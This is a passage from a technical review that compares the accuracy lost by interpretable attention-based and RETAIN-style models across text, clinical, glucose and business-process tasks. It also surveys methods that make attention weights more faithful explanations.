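The reason lies in training. A network learns from an error signal that starts at the readout and travels back through the steps, usually shrinking on the way. If the readout receives only the final states, the signal enters at the two ends of the text. After training on 500 reviews, the signal in the middle of a review was on the order of one millionth. An attention summary connects every hidden state directly to the readout, so the middle words affect training from the start. Maini and colleagues also trained both versions on reviews with unrelated Wikipedia sentences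 on either side. With 10,000 such reviews, the final-state version scored 50.3 per cent, about the same as guessing, and the restricted version scored 86.7 per cent.

Max-pooling, which takes the largest value of each entry across all the words, is a stronger baseline. It has the same direct connections as attention but no weights to inspect. Attention was more accurate on IMDb with 10,000 reviews (89.0 against 87.8) but less accurate on Yahoo with 2,000 answers (54.2 against 56.3). In pretrained transformers, which don't have the LSTM's fading signal, the choice of pooling changed IMDb accuracy by only about 0.2 points.

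These results concern the least restrictive arrangement. Wiegreffe and Pinter's scores give a rough estimate of the loss under a much stricter one. Their simple network, which processes each word separately, had an F1 score 0.014 to 0.018 below their LSTM's on film reviews and anaemia, and 0.076 below on diabetes. That network could not use context at all, so these gaps reflect more than the restriction on the readout.

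### Forecasting blood glucose

RETAIN lies between these designs because it keeps its inputs separate but uses recurrent networks to set their weights. De Bois, El Yacoubi and Ammi (2020), in *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention*, tested it on predicting a diabetic person's blood glucose 30 minutes ahead, a task quite unlike predicting heart failure.

De Bois and colleagues used two datasets of six patients each. IDIAB covers people with type 2 diabetes for about a month, and OhioT1DM covers people with type 1 for eight weeks. The models received three hours of glucose readings, carbohydrate intake and insulin doses at five-minute intervals. The researchers changed RETAIN's last step to output a number instead of a probability, and ran its recurrent networks forwards in time because running them backwards brought no benefit.

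Six patients provide little data for a neural network, and patients differ, so the researchers first trained each network on the other patients in the dataset and then adjusted it to the target patient. The decision-tree models could not use this method, and each learned from a single patient's data, which probably explains part of their larger errors.

The table gives the root mean squared error in milligrams per decilitre and the results of a clinical error grid, which classifies each forecast as accurate, a benign error or erroneous.

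| Model | IDIAB, error | IDIAB, accurate | IDIAB, erroneous | OhioT1DM, error | OhioT1DM, accurate | OhioT1DM, erroneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 24.45 | 88.18% | 3.44% | 23.87 | 79.07% | 4.12% |
| Random forest | 22.35 | 92.15% | 3.09% | 22.03 | 83.67% | 4.44% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 21.97 | 91.80% | 3.15% | 21.43 | 83.09% | 4.84% |
| LSTM | 19.27 | 92.12% | 2.31% | 19.68 | 79.37% | 5.02% |
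| Convolutional network | 18.51 | 92.23% | 2.50% | 19.27 | 78.73% | 5.31% |
| RETAIN | 19.49 | 92.41% | 2.43% | 20.29 | 80.98% | 4.74% |

RETAIN's error was 1.1 per cent larger than the LSTM's on IDIAB and 3.1 per cent larger on OhioT1DM. It was 5.3 per cent larger than that of the convolutional network, the best model, on both datasets. This last difference is about 1 milligram per decilitre, while hypoglycaemia begins when blood glucose falls below 70 milligrams per decilitre.

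On the clinical grid, RETAIN had the highest share of accurate forecasts among the three neural networks on both datasets. The grid also checks whether the change from one forecast to the next is realistic, so a model with smooth forecasts can do well despite larger errors. The random forest had the highest share of accurate forecasts on OhioT1DM, even though its error was clearly larger than that of any of the networks. During hypoglycaemia, RETAIN was accurate 57 per cent of the time on IDIAB, compared with 52 per cent for the LSTM. On OhioT1DM, RETAIN was accurate 44 per cent of the time and the LSTM 46 per cent.

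The comparison with the LSTM is not quite even. The LSTM had two layers of 256 units, while each of RETAIN's two recurrent networks had one layer of 128, so the LSTM had nearly four times as many parameters. But De Bois and colleagues searched for good sizes for RETAIN on this task and took the LSTM's settings from an earlier study. With twelve patients, a gap of 1 per cent could also be chance. The errors varied far more between patients than between networks, but all the models were tested on the same patients, so the comparison is more precise than that spread suggests.

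De Bois and colleagues think RETAIN falls short because it can't use old readings efficiently. Readings more than an hour old contributed almost nothing to its forecasts, whereas their earlier models had benefited from a longer history. They may be right, but the contributions can't establish this because they leave out any effect of old readings on the weights of recent ones. Removing the old readings and measuring the error again would settle the question.

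### One hidden state for each variable

In *Exploring Interpretable LSTM Neural Networks over Multi-Variable Data*, Guo, Lin and Antulov-Fantulin (2019) restricted a forecasting model in a different direction. They wanted to know which variable mattered, such as wind or air pressure in a forecast of air pollution. Their IMV-LSTM gives each variable its own hidden state. For each variable $n$, attention over time produces a summary $g^n$, and a small readout turns $g^n$ and the last hidden state $h_T^n$ into a forecast $\mu_n$. The final forecast is a weighted sum:

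$$\hat y = \sum_n \pi_n\,\mu_n$$

The weights $\pi_n$ come from a softmax. This restricts the model across variables but not across time, because each small readout still receives a hidden state (arrangement 1).

Guo and colleagues report no loss of accuracy, but they did not test a plain LSTM, so their results show only that IMV-LSTM was more accurate than other kinds of forecaster. It had the lowest errors on all four of their datasets, which cover air pollution in Beijing, the output of an Italian solar plant, indoor temperature and the NASDAQ 100 share index.

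A comparison between two versions of IMV-LSTM is more useful. In the first, the gates that update each hidden state receive information from all the variables. In the second, each variable has a separate LSTM, and the variables are combined only in the final weighted sum. The second version had slightly lower error on air pollution (24.29 against 24.47) and solar power (156.32 against 157.32), and much lower error on indoor temperature (0.009 against 0.015) and the share index (0.09 against 0.27). Keeping the variables separate did not reduce accuracy here, even though it made the network smaller.

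RETAIN was one of the rivals and did badly on three of the four datasets.

| Dataset | RETAIN | Penalised linear regression | Attention-based encoder–decoder | Stricter IMV-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | 31.12 | 26.31 | 25.31 | 24.29 |
| Solar power | 250.69 | 168.22 | 163.29 | 156.32 |
| Indoor temperature | 0.048 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.009 |
| NASDAQ 100 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

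The linear regression results cast doubt on whether RETAIN's restriction explains these gaps. RETAIN can imitate a linear regression on a fixed window almost exactly if its recurrent networks produce weights that depend only on position in the window. Yet its error on solar power was 49 per cent larger than the regression's, so it probably trained badly. Guo and colleagues did search over layer sizes for the models they compared with their own, so simple neglect is not the cause. On the share index, RETAIN's error varied by 0.07 across five training runs around an average of 0.12, which also suggests unstable training.

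### The next step in a loan application

*Building Interpretable Models for Business Process Prediction* (Wickramanayake, He and colleagues, 2021) compares two restricted models that differ in how easily a person can inspect them. Both predict the next activity in logs of loan applications at a Dutch bank. Each event in the logs has an activity, the employee or system that carried it out, and the time since the application began.

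The "shared" model closely follows RETAIN but uses bidirectional networks. It turns activities and employees into learned vectors, so one entry of a vector can stand for a mixture of activities. The "specialised" model leaves out that step, so each entry of its summary belongs to one activity, one employee or the elapsed time. It uses a separate network to set the weights for each of these three kinds of information.

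The more inspectable design was slightly less accurate on all four versions of the log. It scored 77.74 per cent on the whole log, compared with 78.61 for the other design, 74.86 compared with 74.88 on application events, 81.60 compared with 82.05 on offers, and 83.75 compared with 84.39 on manual work. These losses are small, all under one percentage point, and the researchers don't report how much accuracy varied across training runs. They found that some of the specialised model's explanations made more sense to someone who knew the process. For instance, when it predicted that a customer would return an offer, it gave most weight to the last time the bank had sent one.

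The accuracy lost relative to unrestricted models is harder to judge, because Wickramanayake and colleagues took those models' scores from a published benchmark. A recurrent network by Hinkka and colleagues beat the shared model by 1.2 to 4.4 points on three versions of the log, but the shared model beat it by 17 points on manual work. Wickramanayake and colleagues attribute the 17-point lead to elapsed time, which they say the benchmark's models did not receive. If so, that lead does not measure the effect of the restriction, and the shared model's losses on the other three versions may also have causes unrelated to the restriction.

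### RETAIN on other hospital records

The best recent evidence on RETAIN comes from *PyHealth 2.0* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software toolkit for medical prediction and compares the models in it. The comparison uses American hospital records from three public databases (MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and eICU) to predict deaths, readmissions, lengths of stay and prescribed drugs. Wu and colleagues trained every model for 20 passes through the data with the toolkit's default settings, and deliberately did no tuning or pretraining.

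RETAIN scored below the plain recurrent network on seven of the eight tasks. On the five that use AUC, it was behind by 0.009 on average. The exception was predicting deaths in eICU, where RETAIN led by 0.014. But on that task its area under the precision–recall curve was lower (0.181 against 0.214), and that measure depends more on picking out the few patients who die.

If the two models were equally good, one or the other would lose at least seven of eight independent comparisons about 7 per cent of the time. The pattern is therefore suggestive, but the tasks share patients, so they are not independent. On MIMIC-III both models had AUCs below 0.58, barely better than guessing, so it hardly matters which was ahead. The limit of 20 passes may also have held RETAIN back, since it needed about 30 in Choi and colleagues' heart-failure test. Jimeng Sun is an author of both papers, so the test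 is not fully independent of the RETAIN paper, though RETAIN did not do well in it.

Two other medical studies have used RETAIN successfully, but they don't show whether it loses accuracy, because neither compares it with an unrestricted network given the same inputs. *Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma* reports an AUC of about 0.95 for liver cancer, roughly 0.1 higher than another model, DeepHit, and suggests that RETAIN did better because it used more of each patient's history. In *Predicting Postoperative Hospital Stays Using Nursing Narratives*, RETAIN predicted long stays after surgery with an AUC of 0.81, against 0.58 for a physician.

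### Older networks and newer training

RETAIN dates from 2016, so the accuracy gap between it and a modern model reflects its age as well as its restriction. *BEHRT* (Li, Rao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a transformer for health records and tested it on 1.6 million British patients. The model predicted which of 301 conditions a patient would develop, with average precision 8.0 to 10.8 percentage points higher than that of earlier deep-learning models, including RETAIN.

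Much of that gap may come from differences in pretraining and inputs rather than from what the readout receives. Before learning to predict diseases, BEHRT was pretrained to fill in diagnoses that the researchers had hidden or replaced. It also received the patient's age at every diagnosis. A designer could pretrain RETAIN's recurrent networks too, or add age to its inputs.

The transformer design alone brings no reliable gain on hospital records. In Wu and colleagues' tests, both RETAIN and the plain recurrent network beat a transformer without pretraining on most of the eight tasks, RETAIN on six and the recurrent network on five. *MiGHT-EHR* (2026) compared a gated recurrent network with a transformer at predicting deaths, readmissions and lengths of stay in the two MIMIC databases. On five of the six tasks, the two models were within one percentage point of each other on the first measure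 listed. On deaths in MIMIC-IV, the transformer was 5.6 points ahead in AUC.

The training objective can affect accuracy far more than restricting the model to its attention summary. *One Loss to Rule Them All* (2026) compares transformers trained on MIMIC-IV with different objectives. Their AUCs ranged from 0.898 to 0.965 for predicting death and from 0.714 to 0.745 for readmission. The range for death is more than twice as wide as RETAIN's largest AUC deficit against the recurrent network in Wu and colleagues' tests. A hospital that replaced RETAIN with a well-trained modern model might therefore gain a lot of accuracy, but most of the gain could come from the training. These comparisons don't measure how much a restricted model would gain from the same training.

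### The measured costs side by side

The table shows the comparisons that come closest to isolating the restriction's effect. Costs are in the units of each measure, and a positive cost means the restricted model did worse. The last column lists what the researchers kept the same or nearly the same for both models. The table omits IMV-LSTM because it had no unrestricted baseline, and Tutek and Šnajder's results because too much else differed between the models. Wiegreffe and Pinter's baseline is itself an arrangement 2 model, though a loosely restricted one.

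| Source | Task and measure | Arrangement | Rival | Restricted | Rival's score | Cost | Matched in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | IMDb, 1,000 examples, accuracy (%) | 2 | Final states | 75.7 | 64.7 | −11.0 | Size, data, settings |
| | IMDb, 10,000 examples, accuracy (%) | 2 | Final states | 89.0 | 86.6 | −2.4 | Size, data, settings |
| | Yahoo, 1,000 examples, accuracy (%) | 2 | Final states | 47.3 | 38.3 | −9.0 | Size, data, settings |
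| | Yahoo, 10,000 examples, accuracy (%) | 2 | Final states | 65.1 | 63.5 | −1.6 | Size, data, settings |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter | Diabetes, F1 | Near 4 | LSTM with attention | 0.699 | 0.775 | 0.076 | Data |
| | Anaemia, F1 | Near 4 | LSTM with attention | 0.920 | 0.938 | 0.018 | Data |
| | SST, F1 | Near 4 | LSTM with attention | 0.817 | 0.831 | 0.014 | Data |
| | IMDb, F1 | Near 4 | LSTM with attention | 0.888 | 0.902 | 0.014 | Data |
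| Choi and colleagues | Heart failure, AUC | 3 | Recurrent network | 0.8705 | 0.8706 | 0.0001 | Size, data |
| | Next visit, recall in top 10 (%) | 3 | Recurrent network | 67.74 | 69.09 | 1.35 | Size, data |
| Wu and colleagues | MIMIC-III deaths, AUC | 3 | Recurrent network | 0.5493 | 0.5778 | 0.0285 | Data, no tuning |
| | MIMIC-III readmission, AUC | 3 | Recurrent network | 0.5500 | 0.5549 | 0.0049 | Data, no tuning |
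| | MIMIC-IV deaths, AUC | 3 | Recurrent network | 0.7250 | 0.7481 | 0.0231 | Data, no tuning |
| | MIMIC-IV length of stay, accuracy | 3 | Recurrent network | 0.4341 | 0.4567 | 0.0226 | Data, no tuning |
| | MIMIC-IV drugs, overlap with true list | 3 | Recurrent network | 0.4234 | 0.4301 | 0.0067 | Data, no tuning |
| | eICU deaths, AUC | 3 | Recurrent network | 0.6836 | 0.6693 | −0.0143 | Data, no tuning |
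| | eICU length of stay, accuracy | 3 | Recurrent network | 0.3796 | 0.3912 | 0.0116 | Data, no tuning |
| | eICU readmission, AUC | 3 | Recurrent network | 0.8058 | 0.8071 | 0.0013 | Data, no tuning |
| De Bois and colleagues | Glucose, type 2, error | 3 | LSTM | 19.49 | 19.27 | 0.22 | Data |
| | Glucose, type 1, error | 3 | LSTM | 20.29 | 19.68 | 0.61 | Data |
| Wickramanayake and colleagues | Whole loan log, accuracy (%) | 3 | Recurrent network | 78.61 | 79.76 | 1.15 | Little |
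| | Application events, accuracy (%) | 3 | Recurrent network | 74.88 | 79.27 | 4.39 | Little |
| | Offers, accuracy (%) | 3 | Recurrent network | 82.05 | 85.51 | 3.46 | Little |
| | Manual work, accuracy (%) | 3 | Recurrent network | 84.39 | 67.24 | −17.15 | Little |

### Chance, tuning and selective reporting

Many of these accuracy losses are small enough for chance to matter. The same network ends up slightly different when trained from a different random starting point. In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026), AUCs on MIMIC-IV typically varied by only about 0.001 across three starting points. The choice of test patients usually has a larger effect. *One Loss to Rule Them All* gives uncertainties of about 0.003 for readmission and 0.02 or more for stroke, which is rarer.

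By that standard, RETAIN's deficit of 0.001 on eICU readmission is negligible, and its deficit of 0.023 on MIMIC-IV deaths is probably real. Wu and colleagues publish only one score per model for these tasks, so the margins used here come from other experiments on similar data.

In a small study, noise can look like a gain in accuracy. In *Interpretable clinical prediction via attention-based neural network*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) added attention weights to a network that predicts readmission for heart-failure patients. This network does not read sequences, but the same statistical problem applies to models that do. The study had 736 patients, about 147 of them in the test set. The AUC was 0.691 with attention and 0.683 without, and each figure varied by more than 0.04 across ten repetitions. Chen, Dong and colleagues concluded that attention improves the network, citing a significance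 test that compared the models' predicted labels, but two models can differ significantly in how many patients they label as likely to return and still be equally accurate.

Tuning and data preparation can affect accuracy much more than the restriction does. For predicting deaths in MIMIC-IV, Wu and colleagues' recurrent network had an AUC of 0.748, while the gated recurrent network in *MiGHT-EHR* had 0.630. This difference is five times as large as RETAIN's deficit on that task, even though the database and the broad task are the same. Comparisons across papers are therefore nearly useless for measuring the accuracy lost to the restriction, which is the main reason to discount the loan results.

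Researchers who propose a restricted model want its accuracy loss to look small, and those who propose a successor want RETAIN to look weak. The results fit these interests. RETAIN's own paper reports the smallest deficit in the table, while the papers on BEHRT and IMV-LSTM report some of the largest. The uneven tuning effort that Rudin warns about could produce this pattern without any dishonesty. The middling results from Wu and colleagues are therefore more valuable, because they used default settings for every model, though default settings can still suit one model better than another. Studies in which an interpretable model failed badly may also have gone unpublished, which would make the published losses too low.

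### The pattern by task

In text classification, restricting the readout to a weighted sum of LSTM states causes no measurable loss of accuracy and often improves it, especially when texts are long and training examples are few. This result is the best controlled, but it tests the least demanding restriction. Removing context from both the vectors and the attention scores lowers F1 by 0.01 to 0.02 on the film review and anaemia datasets, and by several times that on the diabetes dataset.

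On patient records, RETAIN's separate sum over visits usually lowers accuracy a little. The measured loss in AUC is typically 0.01 and at most about 0.03. The loss is smallest for predicting readmission, at 0.005 or less. Predictions of length of stay lose accuracy more consistently, by one to two percentage points. The near-tie on heart failure is at the favourable end of this range, so it is a poor guide to what a hospital should expect on a new task.

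For numerical forecasts, the glucose study suggests an error 1 to 3 per cent larger than an LSTM's and about 5 per cent larger than the best network's. RETAIN's much larger errors on solar power and indoor temperature suggest that it can be hard to train on continuous measurements. They are weak evidence that a weighted sum can't make those forecasts, since linear regression, which is also a weighted sum, made them better. For predicting the next event in a business process, the restriction may lower accuracy by one to four points, but a researcher would have to retrain the competing model on the same inputs to confirm this.

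## What it costs to make the weights faithful

The accuracy losses measured so far are for models whose weights often explain little. Making the weights explain more requires another change to the model, which could reduce accuracy further. Most researchers who have tried this started from LSTM classifiers whose readout receives a weighted sum of hidden states (arrangement 2).

### Hidden states that point the same way

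Mohankumar and colleagues trace the problem to the hidden states. The attention summary is a weighted average of these states, so if they are nearly identical, any weights give nearly the same summary. This would explain why Jain and Wallace could shuffle the weights with so little effect.

They measure the similarity by conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the states:

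$$\text{conicity}(H)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos(h_t,\bar h),\qquad \bar h=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t$$

A cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If $T$ states of equal length are all at right angles, their conicity is $1/\sqrt T$. That is 0.24 for a sentence of 17 words, the average length in SST, and about 0.02 for a hospital discharge summary of 2,000 words. Random vectors had almost exactly these conicities. The LSTM's hidden states had a conicity of 0.68 on SST, 0.46 on the anaemia records, and between 0.43 and 0.77 across all the datasets.

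High conicity suggests that the weights may be meaningless but doesn't prove it. The states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a conicity of 0.995. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the summary (10, 0.8), and swapping them gives (10, −0.8), so a readout that uses only the second entry would reverse its answer. Adding the same long vector to every state also pushes conicity towards 1, but because the weights sum to one, this only adds a constant to a linear readout's score. The case against the ordinary LSTM therefore depends on how much its predictions change when the weights change.

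### Keeping the hidden states apart

Mohankumar and colleagues tried two remedies. The orthogonal LSTM computes a proposed state $\hat h_t$ in the usual way and then removes the part that points in the direction of the earlier states:

$$h_t=\hat h_t-\frac{\hat h_t^\top s_t}{s_t^\top s_t}\,s_t,\qquad s_t=\sum_{i<t}h_i$$

If the earlier states add up to (2, 0) and the proposed state is (3, 1), the new state is (0, 1). The network can't adjust how strictly this rule applies.

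The diversity LSTM keeps the ordinary network and adds conicity to the training loss:

$$L=-\ln p(y)+\lambda\,\text{conicity}(H)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The penalty's strength $\lambda$ was 0.5 on most datasets, 0.2 on questions about CNN news articles and 0.1 on SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Training with the penalty cut conicity by 71 to 93 per cent.

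The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column is for a model that applies attention to separately processed words, which is close to arrangement 4.

| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM | Separate words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST film reviews | 81.8 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| IMDb film reviews | 89.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| Yelp reviews | 95.6 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
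| Amazon reviews | 93.7 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 87.9 |
| Anaemia records | 88.5 | 90.1 | 90.2 | 88.3 |
| Diabetes records | 92.3 | 92.0 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 93.6 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 87.7 |
| Tweets about drug reactions | 87.0 | 87.0 | 83.2 | 80.6 |
| SNLI | 78.2 | 77.0 | 76.5 | 75.4 |
| Quora paraphrases | 78.7 | 78.4 | 78.6 | 77.8 |
| bAbI stories, one fact needed | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 42.0 |
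| bAbI stories, two facts | 40.1 | 40.2 | 56.1 | 33.2 |
| bAbI stories, three facts | 47.7 | 50.9 | 51.2 | 31.6 |
| CNN questions | 63.1 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 37.4 |

The diversity penalty lowered accuracy on nine of the 14 tasks and raised it on five, with an average loss of half a percentage point. Most of the changes are too small to interpret individually, since Mohankumar and colleagues report one score per model with no range. On SST, the random choice of test sentences alone gives a standard error of about one point. The drop on 20 Newsgroups is only eight or nine articles. The loss of 4.9 points on CNN questions is probably real, and it occurred even with a weaker penalty. The orthogonal LSTM's effect on accuracy was less predictable. It gained 16 points on one bAbI task but lost 5.3 on diabetes and 8.8 on CNN.

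The last column matters because models that read each word separately already have weights that agree fairly well with other measures of importance. The diversity LSTM is only worth training where it beats them. On SST it does not, and on IMDb it keeps only a fifth of the ordinary LSTM's lead over them, so the simplest model would do for film reviews. On tasks that depend on context, the penalty preserves most of that lead, with 86 per cent kept on Amazon reviews and 81 per cent on CNN questions.

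A penalty on similarity can lower accuracy by more than this. *Efficient Neural Controlled Differential Equations via Attentive Kernel Smoothing* (2026) describes a newer model that uses several sets of attention weights to recognise hand gestures from motion recordings. Adding a penalty to make those sets differ from one another reduced accuracy from 92.05 to 87.50 per cent. The comparison is loose because that penalty acts on the weights rather than the hidden states.

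### What the diversity penalty bought

Mohankumar and colleagues repeated Serrano and Smith's test, erasing hidden states in order of attention weight until the decision changed. On several datasets, the ordinary LSTM kept its decision until most of the states were erased, while both modified LSTMs changed theirs much sooner. Shuffling the attention weights also changed the modified LSTMs' outputs far more than the ordinary LSTM's. The erasure test had two exceptions. Decisions changed late when the task was to judge whether two questions are paraphrases, because that requires most of the words. In question answering, even the ordinary LSTM changed its decision quickly, because it already put its weight on the words of the answer.

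Agreement between the weights and the gradients, measured by Pearson correlation rather than Kendall's τ, rose on 13 of the 14 tasks. It rose from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon reviews and from 0.19 to 0.58 on Quora questions, but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI.

The ordinary LSTM gave punctuation 28.6 per cent of its attention on Yelp, 34.0 per cent on Amazon and 23.0 per cent on Quora, although punctuation made up only 10 to 12 per cent of the tokens. The diversity LSTM reduced these figures to 3.1, 13.8 and 3.4 per cent, so on Amazon punctuation still got slightly more attention than its share of the tokens. Across the four review datasets, the diversity LSTM gave about 50 per cent more attention to adjectives, which often show whether a review is favourable.

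Fifteen computer science graduates compared heat maps from the two models on 200 examples from each of four datasets, with three graduates judging each example. They preferred the diversity LSTM's map as an explanation in 72.3 per cent of cases on Yelp, 62.2 on SNLI, 88.4 on Quora and 99.0 on the simplest bAbI task. These preferences measure how plausible the maps seem to people, and on SNLI the graduates preferred the diversity LSTM's maps even though its weights agreed less with the gradients.

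The erasure test shows that the weights identify the hidden states that matter, but it doesn't show which words those states represent. The penalty pushes the states apart without tying any of them to its own word, so a network could store each word in the next word's state. Such a network could have very low conicity, and its decisions could flip as soon as erasure began, yet every highlight in the heat map would be one word off. The fall in attention to punctuation suggests that nothing so extreme happened.

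### Tying each hidden state to its word

In later work, Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, addressed this gap directly. Their explanation for unfaithful weights is that a classifier has no reason to preserve information about individual words once it has formed a verdict. They added a penalty on the distance between each hidden state and the embedding of its word:

$$L_{tying}=\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-e_t\rVert^2$$

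As $\delta$ grows, the penalty pulls the hidden states closer to the embeddings. This moves the model from the loosest restricted version toward the strictest, arrangement 4, in which no context reaches the sum or the scores.

Another version of their model hides 15 per cent of the words at random and trains the same LSTM both to predict them and to classify the text. This is meant to be a different way of making the LSTM retain information about the words.

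The table gives F1 scores in per cent, averaged over five training runs, and how many points each trained model lost when Tutek and Šnajder shuffled its attention weights.

| Dataset | F1, ordinary | F1, tied | F1, hidden words | Lost by shuffling, ordinary | Lost, tied | Lost, hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 83.5 | 82.8 | 5.0 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 95.0 | 95.2 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
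| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 91.4 | 91.5 | 14.1 | 43.2 | 66.0 |
| IMDb | 88.3 | 87.1 | 87.5 | 13.4 | 43.3 | 26.5 |
| Anaemia | 92.4 | 91.3 | 89.7 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 37.7 |

Tying lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and made the predictions depend much more on the weights. Attaching each word's embedding to its hidden state made little difference on most datasets. On SST, shuffling the weights reduced that version's accuracy by 4.7 points, about as much as it did for the ordinary model. Presumably the readout can ignore the embedding and keep using the rest of the state.

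Tutek and Šnajder also applied the readout to one hidden state at a time. In the ordinary model for AG News, a single word's hidden state gave the predicted class a probability of 0.887 on average, so it hardly mattered which words got the attention weight. Tying reduced this average to 0.615, closer to the 0.5 that a neutral word should give.

A large loss from shuffling shows that a prediction depends on the weights, but not that the weights are on the right words. Bai and colleagues' models, which signalled their answer by weighting meaningless tokens, would presumably show a large loss too. The tied IMDb model also depended less on its weights when it was deeper. With three LSTM layers instead of one, shuffling lowered its score by 21.3 points, half as much as before, and the ordinary model's by only 1.4. Tutek and Šnajder recommend their methods to anyone who wants to interpret attention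 weights, but call them "by no means foolproof".

### A fixed multiplier for every word

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, left the hidden states alone and changed the sum. Their task-scaled attention learns one number $s_x$ for each word $x$ in the vocabulary, whatever its context, and multiplies the word's term by it:

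$$c=\sum_t \alpha_t\,s_{x_t}\,h_t$$

One version computes this number from a separate weight for each entry of the word's embedding, an idea they took from RETAIN.

Tests of the method covered five encoders, including BERT, and five datasets. With an LSTM, the simplest version's effect on F1 ranged from a gain of 0.04 on SST to a loss of 0.02 on anaemia records. With BERT, F1 stayed the same or fell by up to 0.02. Scores varied by no more than 0.01 across three runs, so the method probably does lower BERT's F1 slightly.

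Scaling improved the explanations that multiply each attention weight by its gradient, but hardly improved those that use the weights alone. With the scoring function of Bahdanau and colleagues, deleting the word with the largest weight changed 8.4 per cent of decisions before scaling and 7.3 per cent after. Deleting the word with the largest product of weight and gradient changed 11.7 per cent before and 14.0 per cent after. The share of words that had to be deleted to change the decision fell only from 0.44 to 0.39 when words were ranked by weight, but from 0.32 to 0.17 when they were ranked by the product.

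The difference arises because the weight alone leaves out $s_x$. With a linear readout and a yes-or-no question, a weight times its gradient is proportional to that term's contribution to the score, which includes $s_x$. Task scaling thus makes the contributions more informative, but a heat map of $\alpha$ would not show the improvement. *The elephant in the interpretability room* argues that people who want to know which inputs mattered should use gradients and similar methods instead of attention, and these results give that advice some support.

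Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that their explanations needed fewer deletions to flip a decision than three standard post-hoc methods in 40 of 50 comparisons. But they applied the post-hoc methods to models without task scaling. A model whose decisions flip more easily will look better explained under any ranking, and the post-hoc methods mostly improved when applied to the scaled models.

### Sparse weights do not help by themselves

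A shorter list of highlighted words is easier to read, so some researchers replaced softmax with functions that can give a weight of exactly zero. Sparsemax, for example, picks the non-negative weights summing to 1 that are closest to the raw scores. For the three-visit patient, whose softmax weights were 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, sparsemax gives 0, 1 and 0.

*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) tested sparse attention in bidirectional LSTMs and two-layer transformers on SST, IMDb and 20 Newsgroups. It first measured how evenly the words of a text influence each hidden state, on a scale from 0 (only one word has influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). The LSTM's states scored 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax on IMDb, and 0.93 and 0.91 on SST. Giving one of these states zero weight removes very little information about its word, because the other states contain traces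 of the same word.

On one measure, making the weights sparser raised their agreement with the importance of the LSTM's hidden states from about 0.8 to about 0.98. Agreement with the importance of the words stayed below 0.5 and tended to fall as the weights became sparser. The researchers suggest that a network with fewer states to draw on stores more context in each. Their experiments were small, and they call the analysis preliminary, but the result fits what the other remedies imply, which is that the weights can't identify words until the vectors they apply to correspond to words.

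### Coefficients that change slowly

The remedies so far concern weighted sums of hidden states. RETAIN has the other problem, in which an opaque network sets the coefficients and can credit one input with another's effect. The stability penalty of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola addresses this. In their model, $f(x)=\sum_i\theta_i(x)x_i$, the effect of a small change to input $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}=\theta_j(x)+\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial \theta_i(x)}{\partial x_j}$$

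The coefficient $\theta_j$ is what a person sees. The sum is the hidden part, the effect that input $j$ has by changing the coefficients. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the hidden part's size:

$$L=L_y+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_x f(x)-\theta(x)\rVert$$

In the kidney disease example, the disease raised a patient's risk only by changing the coefficient of a blood-pressure check. Its whole effect was in the hidden part, so that is the right part to penalise.

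On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's model was 99.11 per cent accurate with no penalty and 98.7 per cent accurate with the strongest penalty they tried ($\lambda=1$). Intermediate penalties gave intermediate accuracies, and the model they used for illustrations scored 99.03 per cent. The error rate rose by almost half, from 0.89 to 1.3 per cent, although the accuracy curve looks nearly flat. They describe a trade-off between stability and accuracy on the COMPAS and breast cancer data, but a penalty often raised accuracy there, probably because it also discouraged overfitting.

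None of their datasets contains sequences. The penalty also relies on small changes to the inputs, but a diagnosis code is either present or absent. A medical version would therefore need to compare records that differ by one code.

For images, their model first converts the pixels into a few learned concepts, then applies the coefficients to those concepts. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, attacked the first stage. They made small changes to the pixels of a 9 so that its concepts resembled those of a 2, while the model still answered 9. The coefficients barely changed, as the penalty is designed to ensure, but the explanation was now nearly the one for a 2. Across the test set, the altered images were typically closer in their concepts to an image of a different digit than unaltered images were to others of their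 own digit. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the concepts need a stability requirement too. The attack doesn't apply to a model whose coefficients act directly on recorded codes, because that model has no concept stage to attack. In arrangement 2, however, the hidden states serve the same role as the concepts, so the same attack would be possible if those states were unstable, even with stable weights.

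### Predicting from a few selected words

A more drastic approach gives the classifier only some of the words. In the design that Lei and colleagues introduced in 2016, one network reads the whole text and gives each word a mark $m_t$ of 1 or 0. A separate classifier then receives only the words marked 1, called the rationale:

$$\hat y=g(m_1x_1,\dots,m_Tx_T),\qquad m_t\in\{0,1\}$$

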